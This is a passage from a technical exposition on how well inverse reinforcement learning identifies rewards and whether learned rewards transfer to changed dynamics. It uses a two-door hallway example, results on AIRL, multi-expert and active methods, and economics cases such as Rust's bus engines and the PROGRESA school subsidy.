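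Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity for a soft-optimal expert in one environment. Cao and colleagues also explain the size of this ambiguity by counting. In the maze of 100 cells with four directions each, a reward for every cell and direction consists of 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each cell. One of them only shifts every reward by the same amount, but the other 99 change which steps look rewarding.

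### The two-door example

The ambiguity is easier to see if we change the hallway slightly, so that both going through a door and the room behind it can carry a reward. The left door leads to room L and the right door to room R, there is no discounting, and the episode ends after the agent visits one room. The expert goes right 73.1% of the time. Let $a$ be the reward for choosing the right door minus the reward for choosing the left, and let $b$ be the reward of room R minus that of room L.

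The value of going right exceeds the value of going left by $a + b$. For a soft-optimal expert, the ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of this difference, so

$$a + b = \log\frac{0.731}{0.269} = 1.$$

The data fix the sum and nothing else. Three of the infinitely many solutions are:

| $a$ (doors) | $b$ (rooms) | A motive that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The expert doesn't care about the doors and prefers what is in room R. |
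| 1 | 0 | The rooms are equally good, but the expert likes the right door, perhaps because it is nearer. |
| 3 | −2 | The expert prefers room L, but the left door is so heavy that going right is usually worth it. |

All three rewards imply going right with probability 0.731, but they differ on which room the expert likes. They are shaped versions of one another. If room R has a potential of 1 and everything else has a potential of 0, entering R earns 1 more and leaving it earns 1 less, which turns the first reward, (0, 1), into (1, 0). Giving R a potential of 3 instead produces (3, −2).

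Cao and colleagues trace the problem to $Q$, which adds the immediate reward to the value of the future. Choices reveal differences in $Q$, but not how much of each difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the future. If the expert were strictly optimal and always went right, the observer would know even less, only that $a + b$ is at least zero.

Watching the expert for longer makes the estimate of the sum more precise. After a hundred evenings its standard error is about 0.23, and after ten thousand it is about 0.02. But $a$ could still be 0, 1 or 3, because every evening is another observation of the same probability. More recordings help where the expert has rarely visited a state. Gleave and Toyer point out that rewards which fit the demonstrations often disagree only about states the expert never showed. The two-door example has no such states, but its reward is still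 ambiguous.

To separate $a$ from $b$, the observer needs a different kind of evidence, such as the expert's choices after someone has swapped the rooms (discussed in the next section). The observer could also ask the expert to compare outcomes that never occur in the hallway, such as reaching room R through the left door. Gleave and Toyer mention that such questions can get around the ambiguity but take more effort to answer.

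### When one environment is enough

Kim and colleagues found conditions under which a single environment does reveal the reward. They consider a soft-optimal expert who always starts in the same state and acts for a fixed number of steps, in an environment where chance plays no part. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so for any two trajectories

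$$\log P(\tau_1) - \log P(\tau_2) = r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2),$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total. Unlimited demonstrations therefore reveal the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant. In the two-door example this is again $a + b = 1$.

To get from totals to the rewards of single steps, the observer has to solve simultaneous equations. Each trajectory gives one equation, which relates how often each action is taken in each state to the trajectory's total reward. If the trajectories are varied enough, the equations have only one solution. Kim and colleagues prove that this happens if there is some number of steps $T_0$ after which the agent could be taking any action in any state, and the episode lasts at least $2T_0$ steps.

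If the agent can reach every state from every other state, a suitable $T_0$ exists exactly when the lengths of the loops have no common factor greater than 1. Cao and colleagues, who extended these results, give an example with three states. The agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, and an episode of seven steps is enough. An action that keeps the agent in the same state also suffices, since it makes a loop of length 1.

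This is consistent with the proof that any function $v$ gives a reward that fits, because that proof assumes no deadline. Shaping changes the total by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the first term doesn't vanish. Trajectories that end in different states then gain different amounts, so shaping alters what the expert does as the end approaches.

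Suppose the expert in the hallway walks in and out of the rooms until a bell rings at a known time, just after a choice of door. The last choice can't depend on the rooms, because there is no time left to collect their rewards, so how often the expert picks each door at that point reveals $a$. Earlier choices reveal $a + b$ as before, and subtracting gives $b$. Because the expert alternates strictly between hallway and room, adding 1 to the reward of both doors and subtracting 1 from the reward of both rooms would still leave every comparison between trajectories unchanged. Letting the expert wait in the hallway would remove this ambiguity.

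Kim and colleagues consider a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from their behaviour in a maze with cheese, traps and the scents of other mice. They advise designing the maze so that a mouse can stay still. But their theorem also requires the mouse to know when the trial will end, plan for that deadline, and value everything the same throughout the trial. Few animals or people act under such a precise deadline. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that economists had already shown that, without one, single-step rewards cannot be identified when every state can follow every other by chance.

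When outcomes depend on chance, demonstrations may not reveal even the total rewards. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which the next state is equally likely to be any state, whatever the agent does. An extra reward of 10 in one state gives the agent no reason to prefer any action, so a soft-optimal expert acts entirely at random, as if all the states were worth the same. Cao and colleagues show that chance is less of a problem when the actions have sufficiently different effects. The results for deterministic environments still hold if, in every state, the agent has at least as many independent ways of influencing the outcome as there are possible next states.

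### How a method picks an answer

When several reward functions fit the demonstrations equally well, an IRL program still has to return one, and its designer's choices determine which. The user usually sees no sign that the others would have fit just as well.

Suppose the program in the two-door example uses the loop from the first section, with all rewards starting at zero. On each pass, the rewards for the right door and room R rise by the same amount, because the learner's visits to each fall short by the same amount. The loop settles at $a = b = 0.5$, but the expert's behaviour doesn't determine this even split. If the programmer had made the steps for rooms ten times larger than the steps for doors, the same evenings would have given $b$ ten times the size of $a$.

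Gleave and Toyer describe maximum entropy as a way to break ties between rewards. It can't break the tie between the three rewards in the table, because they all lead to the same policy, with the same entropy. Ng and Russell's penalty on the total size of the rewards excludes (3, −2), whose sizes add up to 5, but it leaves (0, 1), (1, 0) and every mixture of the two tied.

Many programmers assume that the reward depends only on the state. This forces $a$ to be 0 and attributes the whole preference to room R. Cao and colleagues show that for many policies no such reward exists, so the assumption sometimes conflicts with the data. If both doors led to the same room and the expert still went right 73.1% of the time, no reward that depends only on the room could explain the preference. In the hallway as it stands, the doors lead to different rooms, so the demonstrations would not reveal that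 the assumption was wrong.

Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action, the "anchor action", in every state, and typically set it to zero. Each room in the example allows only one action, so setting its reward to zero makes the rooms equal and gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which is the opposite conclusion from the same evenings. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for changed circumstances may fail. An anchor can be reasonable when outside evidence supports it, for example when the action is to buy nothing.

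Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list many such selection rules, including margins, entropy and penalties on the reward, and note that none guarantees finding the true reward. The purpose of the reward determines which of the remaining ambiguities are harmful.

Bayesian IRL at least shows how much ambiguity remains. It starts from a prior, the probability of each possible reward before seeing any data, and updates it using the demonstrations. Suppose the observer's prior treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After unlimited evenings in the same hallway, the updated mean is 0.5 for both, the same even split as before, but the standard deviation of $a$ has fallen only from 1 to 0.71.

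The prior still determines where the posterior is centred. An observer who was confident that doors hardly matter, and so set the prior standard deviation of $a$ to 0.1, would end up with posterior means of about 0.01 for $a$ and 0.99 for $b$. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian methods had worked only in fairly simple environments, such as those with few states.

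## When does a learned reward survive a change of dynamics?

Potential shaping is harmless while the dynamics stay the same, because every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same behaviour. It matters when someone learns a reward under one set of dynamics and uses it under another, which researchers call transfer. The dynamics might change because a robot's owner replaces its legs, for example, or because a government changes a tax.

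### Swapping the rooms

Suppose someone swaps the rooms in the two-door example, so that the right door now leads to room L and the left door to room R. The expert knows about the swap and wants the same things as before. Going right still earns the reward of the right door, but it now leads to the other room, so its advantage over going left changes from $a + b$ to $a - b$. The three rewards from the previous section all fit the old evenings perfectly, but they disagree about the new ones:

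| Source of the prediction | Goes right before the swap | Goes right after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$, $b = 1$ (prefers room R) | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| $a = 1$, $b = 0$ (prefers the right door) | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| $a = 3$, $b = -2$ (prefers room L, dislikes the left door) | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| Cloned policy | 73.1% | 73.1% |

If the expert really prefers room R, they will reach it on 73.1% of evenings after the swap. The clone will reach it on 26.9%, and a learner that plans with the third reward will reach it on 0.7%, so a learned reward can also transfer much worse than a clone.

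The second reward, which depends only on the action, does exactly as well as the clone. So does the reward $r = \log \pi$ from the second section, because its soft-optimal policy is $\pi$ whatever the dynamics are. Learning this reward and planning with it in a new environment takes more work than cloning the expert and produces the same policy.

Economists call this problem with behavioral cloning the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when the government changes its policies, so a model fitted to the old decisions will mispredict the new ones. Cao and colleagues cite this as the reason to want the specific reward that people face, rather than any reward that fits their behavior.

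If the observer can also watch the expert after the swap, the ambiguity disappears, because the old layout gives $a + b = 1$ and the new one gives $a - b$. If the expert now goes right 26.9% of the time, $a - b = -1$, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If the expert still goes right 73.1% of the time, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. With a hundred evenings of observation in each layout, the estimates of $a$ and $b$ would each have a standard error of about 0.16.

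### Adversarial IRL and rewards on states

Often the observer has demonstrations from only one environment, and then has to restrict the reward instead. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method known as AIRL. Like GAIL, it trains a discriminator, but it gives the discriminator a particular form from which one can extract a reward:

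$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities are known, and $f$ is the part that has to be learned. The learner trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Over an episode, the $-\log \pi$ terms add up to a bonus for acting unpredictably, so the learner is doing ordinary soft-optimal reinforcement learning with $f$ as its reward.

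When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half, so $e^f$ must equal the expert's action probabilities. If $f$ can be any function of state and action, the program therefore learns $f = \log \pi_E$, the reward that only reproduces a clone. Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

The network $g$ is the reward, and it can depend only on the state. The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping. They are meant to capture the part of $f$ that comes from the dynamics, so that it doesn't end up in $g$. After training, the user discards $h$ and trains a new policy on $g$ in the new environment.

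If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ should converge to the true reward and $h$ to the value function, each up to a constant. In the hallway, $g$ can't assign a reward to a door, so AIRL infers that $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ and predicts that the expert will go right 26.9% of the time after the swap. This prediction is right only if the expert cares about the rooms, but AIRL makes it with the same perfect fit even if the expert just likes the right door.

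### What the theorem assumes

Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics under certain conditions. Suppose $r$ is the true reward and $r'$ is another state-only reward that produces the same behaviour. As the previous section explained, the two can differ only by shaping, so for some function $\Phi$

$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big] - \Phi(s).$$

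The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. If the dynamics are deterministic, $\Phi$ must be the same at every state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. Fu and colleagues call two such states "linked", as well as any two states connected by a chain of links. If all the states are linked, which they call the decomposability condition, $\Phi$ is constant and $r'$ differs from $r$ only by a constant. They also prove a converse, that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

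The hallway example shows what can go wrong when states aren't linked. Rooms L and R are linked because the hallway leads to both, but no state leads to both the hallway and a room. As in the previous section, an expert who repeatedly walks in and out of the rooms therefore leaves the reward ambiguous. With no discounting, adding 10 for the hallway and subtracting 10 for each room would fit the demonstrations just as well. If someone then put a chair in the hallway so that the agent could stay there, a planner using the altered reward would sit in the chair forever. Letting the expert wait in the hallway during the demonstrations would have linked all three states.

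The proof can fail when outcomes depend on chance, because the demonstrations then constrain only the average of $\Phi$ over the possible next states. Cao and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All its states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. In their corrected theorem, a state-only reward that fits the expert is unique up to a constant exactly when every non-constant function of the next state has, in at least one state, an average that depends on the action. If the dynamics are deterministic, or if the agent has enough independent actions in every state, this condition is equivalent to all states being linked.

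Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give another counterexample. It has three states. The agent can never leave two of them, and the third leads to each of the three with equal probability. All the states are linked through the third one, but the reward is still ambiguous. Instead of requiring linked states, they propose requiring that $P - I$ have rank $|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses random matrix theory to argue that large environments meet this condition naturally.

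This replacement doesn't solve the problem, however. Cao and colleagues' single-action environment also meets the new condition if every state can follow every other, yet nobody can learn a reward there. The matrix $P$ averages over the expert's actions, so the condition doesn't depend on how the actions differ, and those differences are the only source of information about the reward.

### Mazes and a disabled ant

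To test AIRL, Fu and colleagues trained experts on a known reward and hid that reward from the learner. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and the policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. The version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

In a larger test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. In the demonstrations it went around a wall on the left, and the experimenters then moved the wall so that the point had to go around on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With rewards that could depend on the action, the learner took the old route, which the wall now blocked. A policy copied directly from GAIL scored −29.9, and GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that judges whole trajectories, scored about −40.

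The other test changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged ant learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the reward from AIRL, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, which the expert had never done. It scored 130.3, while the policy copied from GAIL scored −58.8 and GAN-GCL scored about −44. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the ant trained on the learned reward reached only about 41% of that score.

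Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the dynamics don't change. On a simulated running cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, less than half the 1,840 it reached when the reward could also depend on the action. A state-only reward can't, for example, directly penalize effort.

Other researchers later found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, even with soft actor-critic (SAC), a more efficient reinforcement learning algorithm than the one Fu and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SAC, which gives the learner a bonus for acting randomly. If the expert maximises only reward, the learned reward must offset this bonus for SAC to imitate the expert, and the offset depends on the expert's policy in the old environment. So choosing a training algorithm also means assuming something about how the expert chooses actions.

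To fix this, they learn the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which lacks this bonus in their analysis, and use SAC only for training in the new environment. They compared the combinations of the two algorithms on three changes to a maze and two changes to the ant's legs. PPO followed by SAC did best overall and came close to training on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred badly.

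### Learning from several environments

When the reward may depend on actions, the observer needs more than one environment, as in the hallway before and after the swap. Suppose two soft-optimal experts have the same reward but face different dynamics, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and perhaps have different discount factors. The formula from the previous section gives the reward twice, once for each expert, and the two versions must agree:

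$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)V_1(s') = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)V_2(s').$$

The observer knows everything here except the two value functions. A maze of 100 cells with four actions each gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equations determine the value functions up to a constant, and prove that the two experts then reveal the reward up to a constant.

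Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer can carry out. Let $E$ be the matrix that assigns each state's value to all the actions available there, and let $P_i$ be the matrix that averages the next state's value under dynamics $p_i$. Two experts reveal the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E - \gamma_1 P_1,\;\; E - \gamma_2 P_2\,\big] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1,$$

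which is 199 in the maze. They tried 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed. Two versions of a grid with different amounts of random movement also passed, and in both cases the computed reward matched the true one up to a constant.

The environments can even be identical if the experts differ in patience. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the preference for the right door in the original hallway is $a + \gamma b$. Suppose a patient expert, with a discount factor of 1, goes right 73.1% of the time. An expert with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 would go right 62.2% of the time if both experts like room R, but still 73.1% if they like the right door. The observer would have to know how patient each expert is, which is hard when the experts are people.

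Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather, an observer can't identify the reward, even up to a constant, however many experts it watches. An agent that earns an extra 10 on every rainy day has no reason to act differently, since it can't make it rain. The researchers note that variables like this are common in economics and finance.

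This kind of ambiguity may be harmless, though. The extra 10 for rain won't mislead a planner in a new environment unless the agent can control the weather there. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular environment, which is that watching an expert there would reveal nothing further about the reward. When this condition holds, every reward that fits the old experts gives optimal behaviour in the new environment.

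One test used a grid where a random wind pushes the agent around. The reward was never fully identifiable, but a reward learned from four experts, each facing a different wind pattern, gave the right policy for other wind patterns too. In a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, two experts were enough to predict investment in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. The firm's reward became fully identifiable once the observer assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment.

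### How different must the environments be?

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer for an observer who knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a "yes" can be misleading when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, the expert prefers one of two states. Actions have no effect in one environment and a very small effect in the other, and this pair of environments passes the rank test. But the exact opposite of the true reward fits the expert perfectly in the first and almost perfectly in the second, and it leads to poor behaviour in a new environment where actions matter.

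A partial swap in the hallway produces the same problem. Suppose that in the second layout each door leads to the wrong room 5% of the time, and the expert doesn't know when. The preference for the right door is then $a + 0.9b$ instead of $a + b$. Two equations still determine $a$ and $b$, but to find $b$ the observer has to multiply the difference between the two measured preferences by 10, which also multiplies its sampling error by 10. With a hundred evenings in each layout, the standard error of $b$ is about 3.2, compared with 0.16 after a full swap.

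On a graph of $a$ against $b$, each layout confines the reward to a line. The lines for the original layout and the full swap cross at a right angle, while those for the original layout and the partial swap cross at about 3 degrees. If the lines are almost parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between environments by the corresponding angle $\theta$ in larger problems, known as the second principal angle. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward under any dynamics falls short by at most

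$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the environment and on how randomly the expert chooses. Going from 90 degrees to 3 makes this bound more than 700 times larger. The bound is also very pessimistic. With the usual soft-optimal expert, it can grow exponentially with how far ahead the expert looks, and it gets worse as the expert becomes more consistent. In a simulated windy grid, however, transfer did improve as the researchers made the winds that the two experts faced stronger, and so more different.

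They also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to dynamics that are close enough to the original ones. In the partly swapped hallway, the three rewards predict going right 71.1%, 73.1% and 76.9% of the time. An environment that barely differs from the original is of little use for telling rewards apart, but using the wrong reward there also does little harm.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

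If demonstrations are hard to collect and the environment is easy to change, the observer can choose the dynamics for the next demonstration. A robotics laboratory might change the weight of an object before a human operator shows the robot how to lift it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing from a fixed list of dynamics.

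The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each set of dynamics $P$, it computes a matrix $H_P$ which measures how much the expert's behaviour there would respond to a change in the weights. If the response to some change is strong, demonstrations under $P$ are informative about it, and if there is no response, they reveal nothing. Let $H_k$ be the sum of these matrices over the $k$ rounds so far. The value of asking for a demonstration under $P$ is then

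$$g_k(P) = \max_{v}\; \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H_k\, v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the changes to the weights that at least one set of dynamics on the list can reveal. The method picks the dynamics with the highest value. After many evenings in the original hallway, for example, the observer knows $a + b$ well but knows nothing about $a - b$, so the method would choose the swapped layout.

These calculations require a reasonable estimate of the reward, so the method first goes through the list in turn for a warm-up period. Villin and colleagues prove that afterwards the worst shortfall on the list is at most of order

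$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of rounds, $m$ the number of demonstrations per round, $d_U$ the number of independent changes to the reward that the list can reveal, and $d_\star$ a similar number that also accounts for noise. The shortfall falls as $1/n$ because it grows with the square of the error in the reward, and that error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding more dynamics to the list lengthens the warm-up but doesn't slow this rate. For dynamics that are not on the list, there may be a further error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because the new dynamics depend on parts of the reward that nothing on the list reveals.

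In one experiment, the list contained 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. Actively choosing the maze did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the list in order did with 100. The theorem doesn't cover this version of the method, which had no warm-up. The version with the warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal and wandered at random, which showed that the non-goal cells were all worth the same.

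They also tested learned rewards on 1,000 new sets of dynamics, in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method had 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The ten sets of training dynamics differed from each other either about equally or unevenly.

| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
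| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each set of dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation across varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from only one set of dynamics, learning a reward did worse than cloning on both lists. The reward could take a separate value for every state and action, so it could absorb the old dynamics. Varied demonstrations greatly improved IRL, but on the equally different list they also greatly improved an imitation method that learns one policy for all dynamics and no reward. Much of the benefit there came from the variety of the demonstrations. Learning a reward had a clearer advantage on the uneven list, where IRL with active choice had little more than half the imitation method's shortfall.

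When all the training dynamics gave the same information about the reward, it made no difference which were chosen, and imitation did about as well as IRL. All these environments are small enough for exact calculation. The method also has to compute a new optimal policy for each set of dynamics, and the theory assumes that the observer knows how randomly the expert chooses. If the observer is wrong about this, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error.

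### Acting when the reward is still ambiguous

A learner may have to act in a new environment when nobody can collect more demonstrations or justify restricting the reward. For this case, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prefer the policy with the smallest average shortfall over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. A more cautious method minimises the largest possible shortfall instead. Most IRL methods plan with just one of the rewards that fit, which works only if they happen to pick a good one.

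This turns out to be simple to compute. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, the shortfall is the best value attainable under $r$ minus $V^\pi(r)$, the value of $\pi$ under $r$. The best attainable value doesn't depend on which $\pi$ the learner chooses, so minimising the average shortfall means maximising the average of $V^\pi(r)$. Since the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards,

$$\operatorname{average}\big[V^\pi(r)\big] = V^\pi(\bar r),$$

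where $\bar r$ is the average, or centroid, of the rewards that fit. The learner can therefore plan with this one reward. The same argument works if the new environment adds a constraint, such as a limit on fuel.

Suppose the three rewards in the hallway table are the only candidates and are equally likely. After the swap, the right door's advantage over the left is −1, 1 or 5, depending on which reward is true. The average is about 1.67, so a learner that minimises the average shortfall always goes right. A cautious learner goes right five times out of six, which limits its expected shortfall to 0.83 whichever reward is true. A learner that picks one reward could go left or right, depending on which one it picks.

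The result depends heavily on the set of candidates, and here the extreme reward (3, −2) dominates the average. Infinitely many rewards fit, with no limit on their size, so the observer must choose a bounded set and a way to weight it. A common choice is to give equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that some policies are optimal for a larger share of these rewards than others, so an observer who weights them equally assumes, before seeing any demonstrations, that some behaviour is more likely. Lazzati and Metelli construct weights that avoid this bias, derive a formula for the resulting centroid, and give an algorithm that estimates it from recorded demonstrations alone.

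But averaging can't supply the missing information. If the observer of the original hallway gives equal weight to every value of $a$ from −2 to 3, with $b = 1 - a$, the centroid is $a = b = 0.5$. After the swap, this reward makes the two doors equally good. A learner that picks between them at random reaches room R half the time. If the expert prefers room R, that is better than the clone's 26.9% but still below the expert's 73.1%.

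## Where have learned rewards been used in changed environments, and did they work?

Economists have the longest record of using learned rewards in changed environments. They infer people's preferences mainly to forecast how people would respond to untried prices or rules, which is their answer to the Lucas critique. Rust's study of Harold Zurcher's bus engines is the standard example.

### Forecasting the demand for bus engines

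In Rust's model, the state is the mileage $x$ on a bus's engine. Keeping the engine costs $c(x)$ to run the bus. Replacing it costs $\phi$ and resets the mileage to zero, so

$$r(x,\text{keep}) = -c(x), \qquad r(x,\text{replace}) = -\phi - c(0).$$

A cloned policy would be a list of how often Zurcher replaced engines at each mileage. If engines doubled in price, the list would stay the same and its forecast would be wrong. An economist who has estimated $c$ and $\phi$ can raise $\phi$ and re-solve the Bellman equation to predict how often Zurcher would replace engines at the new price. Repeating this for many prices gives a demand curve, even if the price never changed in the data.

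Zurcher's choices alone don't determine these costs. Rust assumed that $\phi$ is the same at every mileage and set $c(0)$ to zero. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that replacement might cost more for a worn engine, because its resale value is lower. An economist also has to assume a distribution for the unobserved influences on each choice. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) notes that this assumption affects both the estimated reward and the model's solution for the new circumstances.

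### A school subsidy in Mexico

Economists can rarely check such forecasts against an experiment, but they could with PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that from 1997 paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, researchers randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to forecast the programme's effect without data on families who had received the money. They published the work in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

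They fitted their model to families in the control villages, and to families in the other villages before the payments began. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child will go to school, work for pay or stay at home.

School was free for everyone, so the data contained no differences in price from which to predict the effect of a subsidy. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead, because a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could earn. They illustrate the idea with one child and one year. Suppose the family values schooling at $\alpha + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ varies randomly around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the child could earn $w$. The family chooses school if $\alpha + \epsilon$ is at least $w$. A subsidy of $b$ has the same effect as lowering the wage by $b$, so the probability of attending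 becomes

$$P(\text{school}) = 1 - F\!\left(\frac{w - b - \alpha}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Families facing different wages reveal $\alpha$ and $\sigma$, and the economist can then put in any subsidy.

Among children aged 12 to 15 whose families received the subsidy, the model predicted attendance to within one percentage point. Actual attendance was about three quarters for both sexes. The model predicted that the subsidy would raise girls' attendance in the treatment villages by 10.1 points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method.

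The forecast was worse for boys. The model predicted about the same effect as for girls, but the measured effect was smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The model predicted boys' attendance under the subsidy accurately, partly because its overestimate of the effect offset its tendency to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points. For children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, it overestimated attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. The sample included only families without farm produce to sell. In the full experiment, the effect on boys was larger and similar to the effect on girls.

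Todd and Wolpin also describe two earlier tests that compared a preference-based model with a purely statistical one, which is closer to cloning. In 1982, a firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise found that a model of workers' preferences, fitted to earlier data, forecast the response better than the statistical model. When Keane and Wolpin forecast the occupations of young men as they got older, the preference-based model did better than the statistical one for white-collar work but worse for blue-collar work.

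With a fitted model, an economist can also compare programmes that nobody has run. Todd and Wolpin estimated that PROGRESA would add about half a year to a child's schooling if it were available throughout a couple's marriage. Paying only for grade six and above, and using the savings to raise the payments, would increase this gain by about a quarter at the same cost per family. Giving families 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions would achieve only about a fifth of the gain, at roughly ten times the cost. The experiment didn't test these forecasts, which also assume that a peso of subsidy affects a family the same way as a peso of the child's wages. Todd and Wolpin couldn't check that assumption without data from after the payments began.

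### When the wrong reward gives the right forecast

A forecast can be correct even if the economist has chosen the wrong reward from those that fit. If $r$ and $r'$ both fit a soft-optimal expert, they differ only by potential shaping (see the section on identifiability). A government payment $g(s,a)$ adds the same amount to both and doesn't change the dynamics, so they still differ only by potential shaping and predict the same response. Even $r = \log \pi$, which only restates a cloned policy, gives the right forecast if the economist adds the payment and solves the model again.

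Unlike a fixed bonus, a percentage change to only some rewards also scales parts of the difference between the candidate reward functions, so that difference is usually no longer potential shaping. In the two-door example, a bonus of 0.5 for choosing the right door raises the share of right turns from 73.1% to 81.8% under all three candidates. Doubling the rewards for the doors instead gives a share of 73.1%, 88.1% or 98.2%, depending on the candidate.

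Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a test of whether a forecast is safe for almost any change an economist might want to study. If only the rewards change, the forecast is safe under all dynamics when the change adds amounts fixed in advance, multiplies every reward by the same number, or adds the same quantity everywhere. Removing an action is also safe if the states and dynamics stay the same. Adding an action is safe only if its reward and dynamics are suitable combinations of those of existing actions.

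By this test, Rust could safely forecast the effect of adding a fixed amount to the cost of replacing an engine, but not the effect of a 10% increase in that cost, such as from higher mechanics' wages, because that answer depends on his assumptions about the costs. The Mexican subsidy was close to a fixed payment, and children's wages showed how much a peso was worth to families. So the experiment tested whether the model described families' choices well, but was a much weaker test of whether Todd and Wolpin had chosen the right reward among those that fit.

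Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm to show how far a forecast can go wrong. Each year, the firm decides whether to operate in a market. It pays 9 to enter and 5.5 a year in fixed costs, and receives 10 if it leaves and sells its equipment. Economists usually identify such a model by assuming that either the sale value or the fixed cost is zero. Both versions fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. When demand is low, a firm outside the market enters 73.0% of the time. The table shows the predicted probability of entry after two subsidies that are worth the same in the true model.

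| Model | Estimated entry cost | Entry after a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry after a 10% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Sale value set to zero | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

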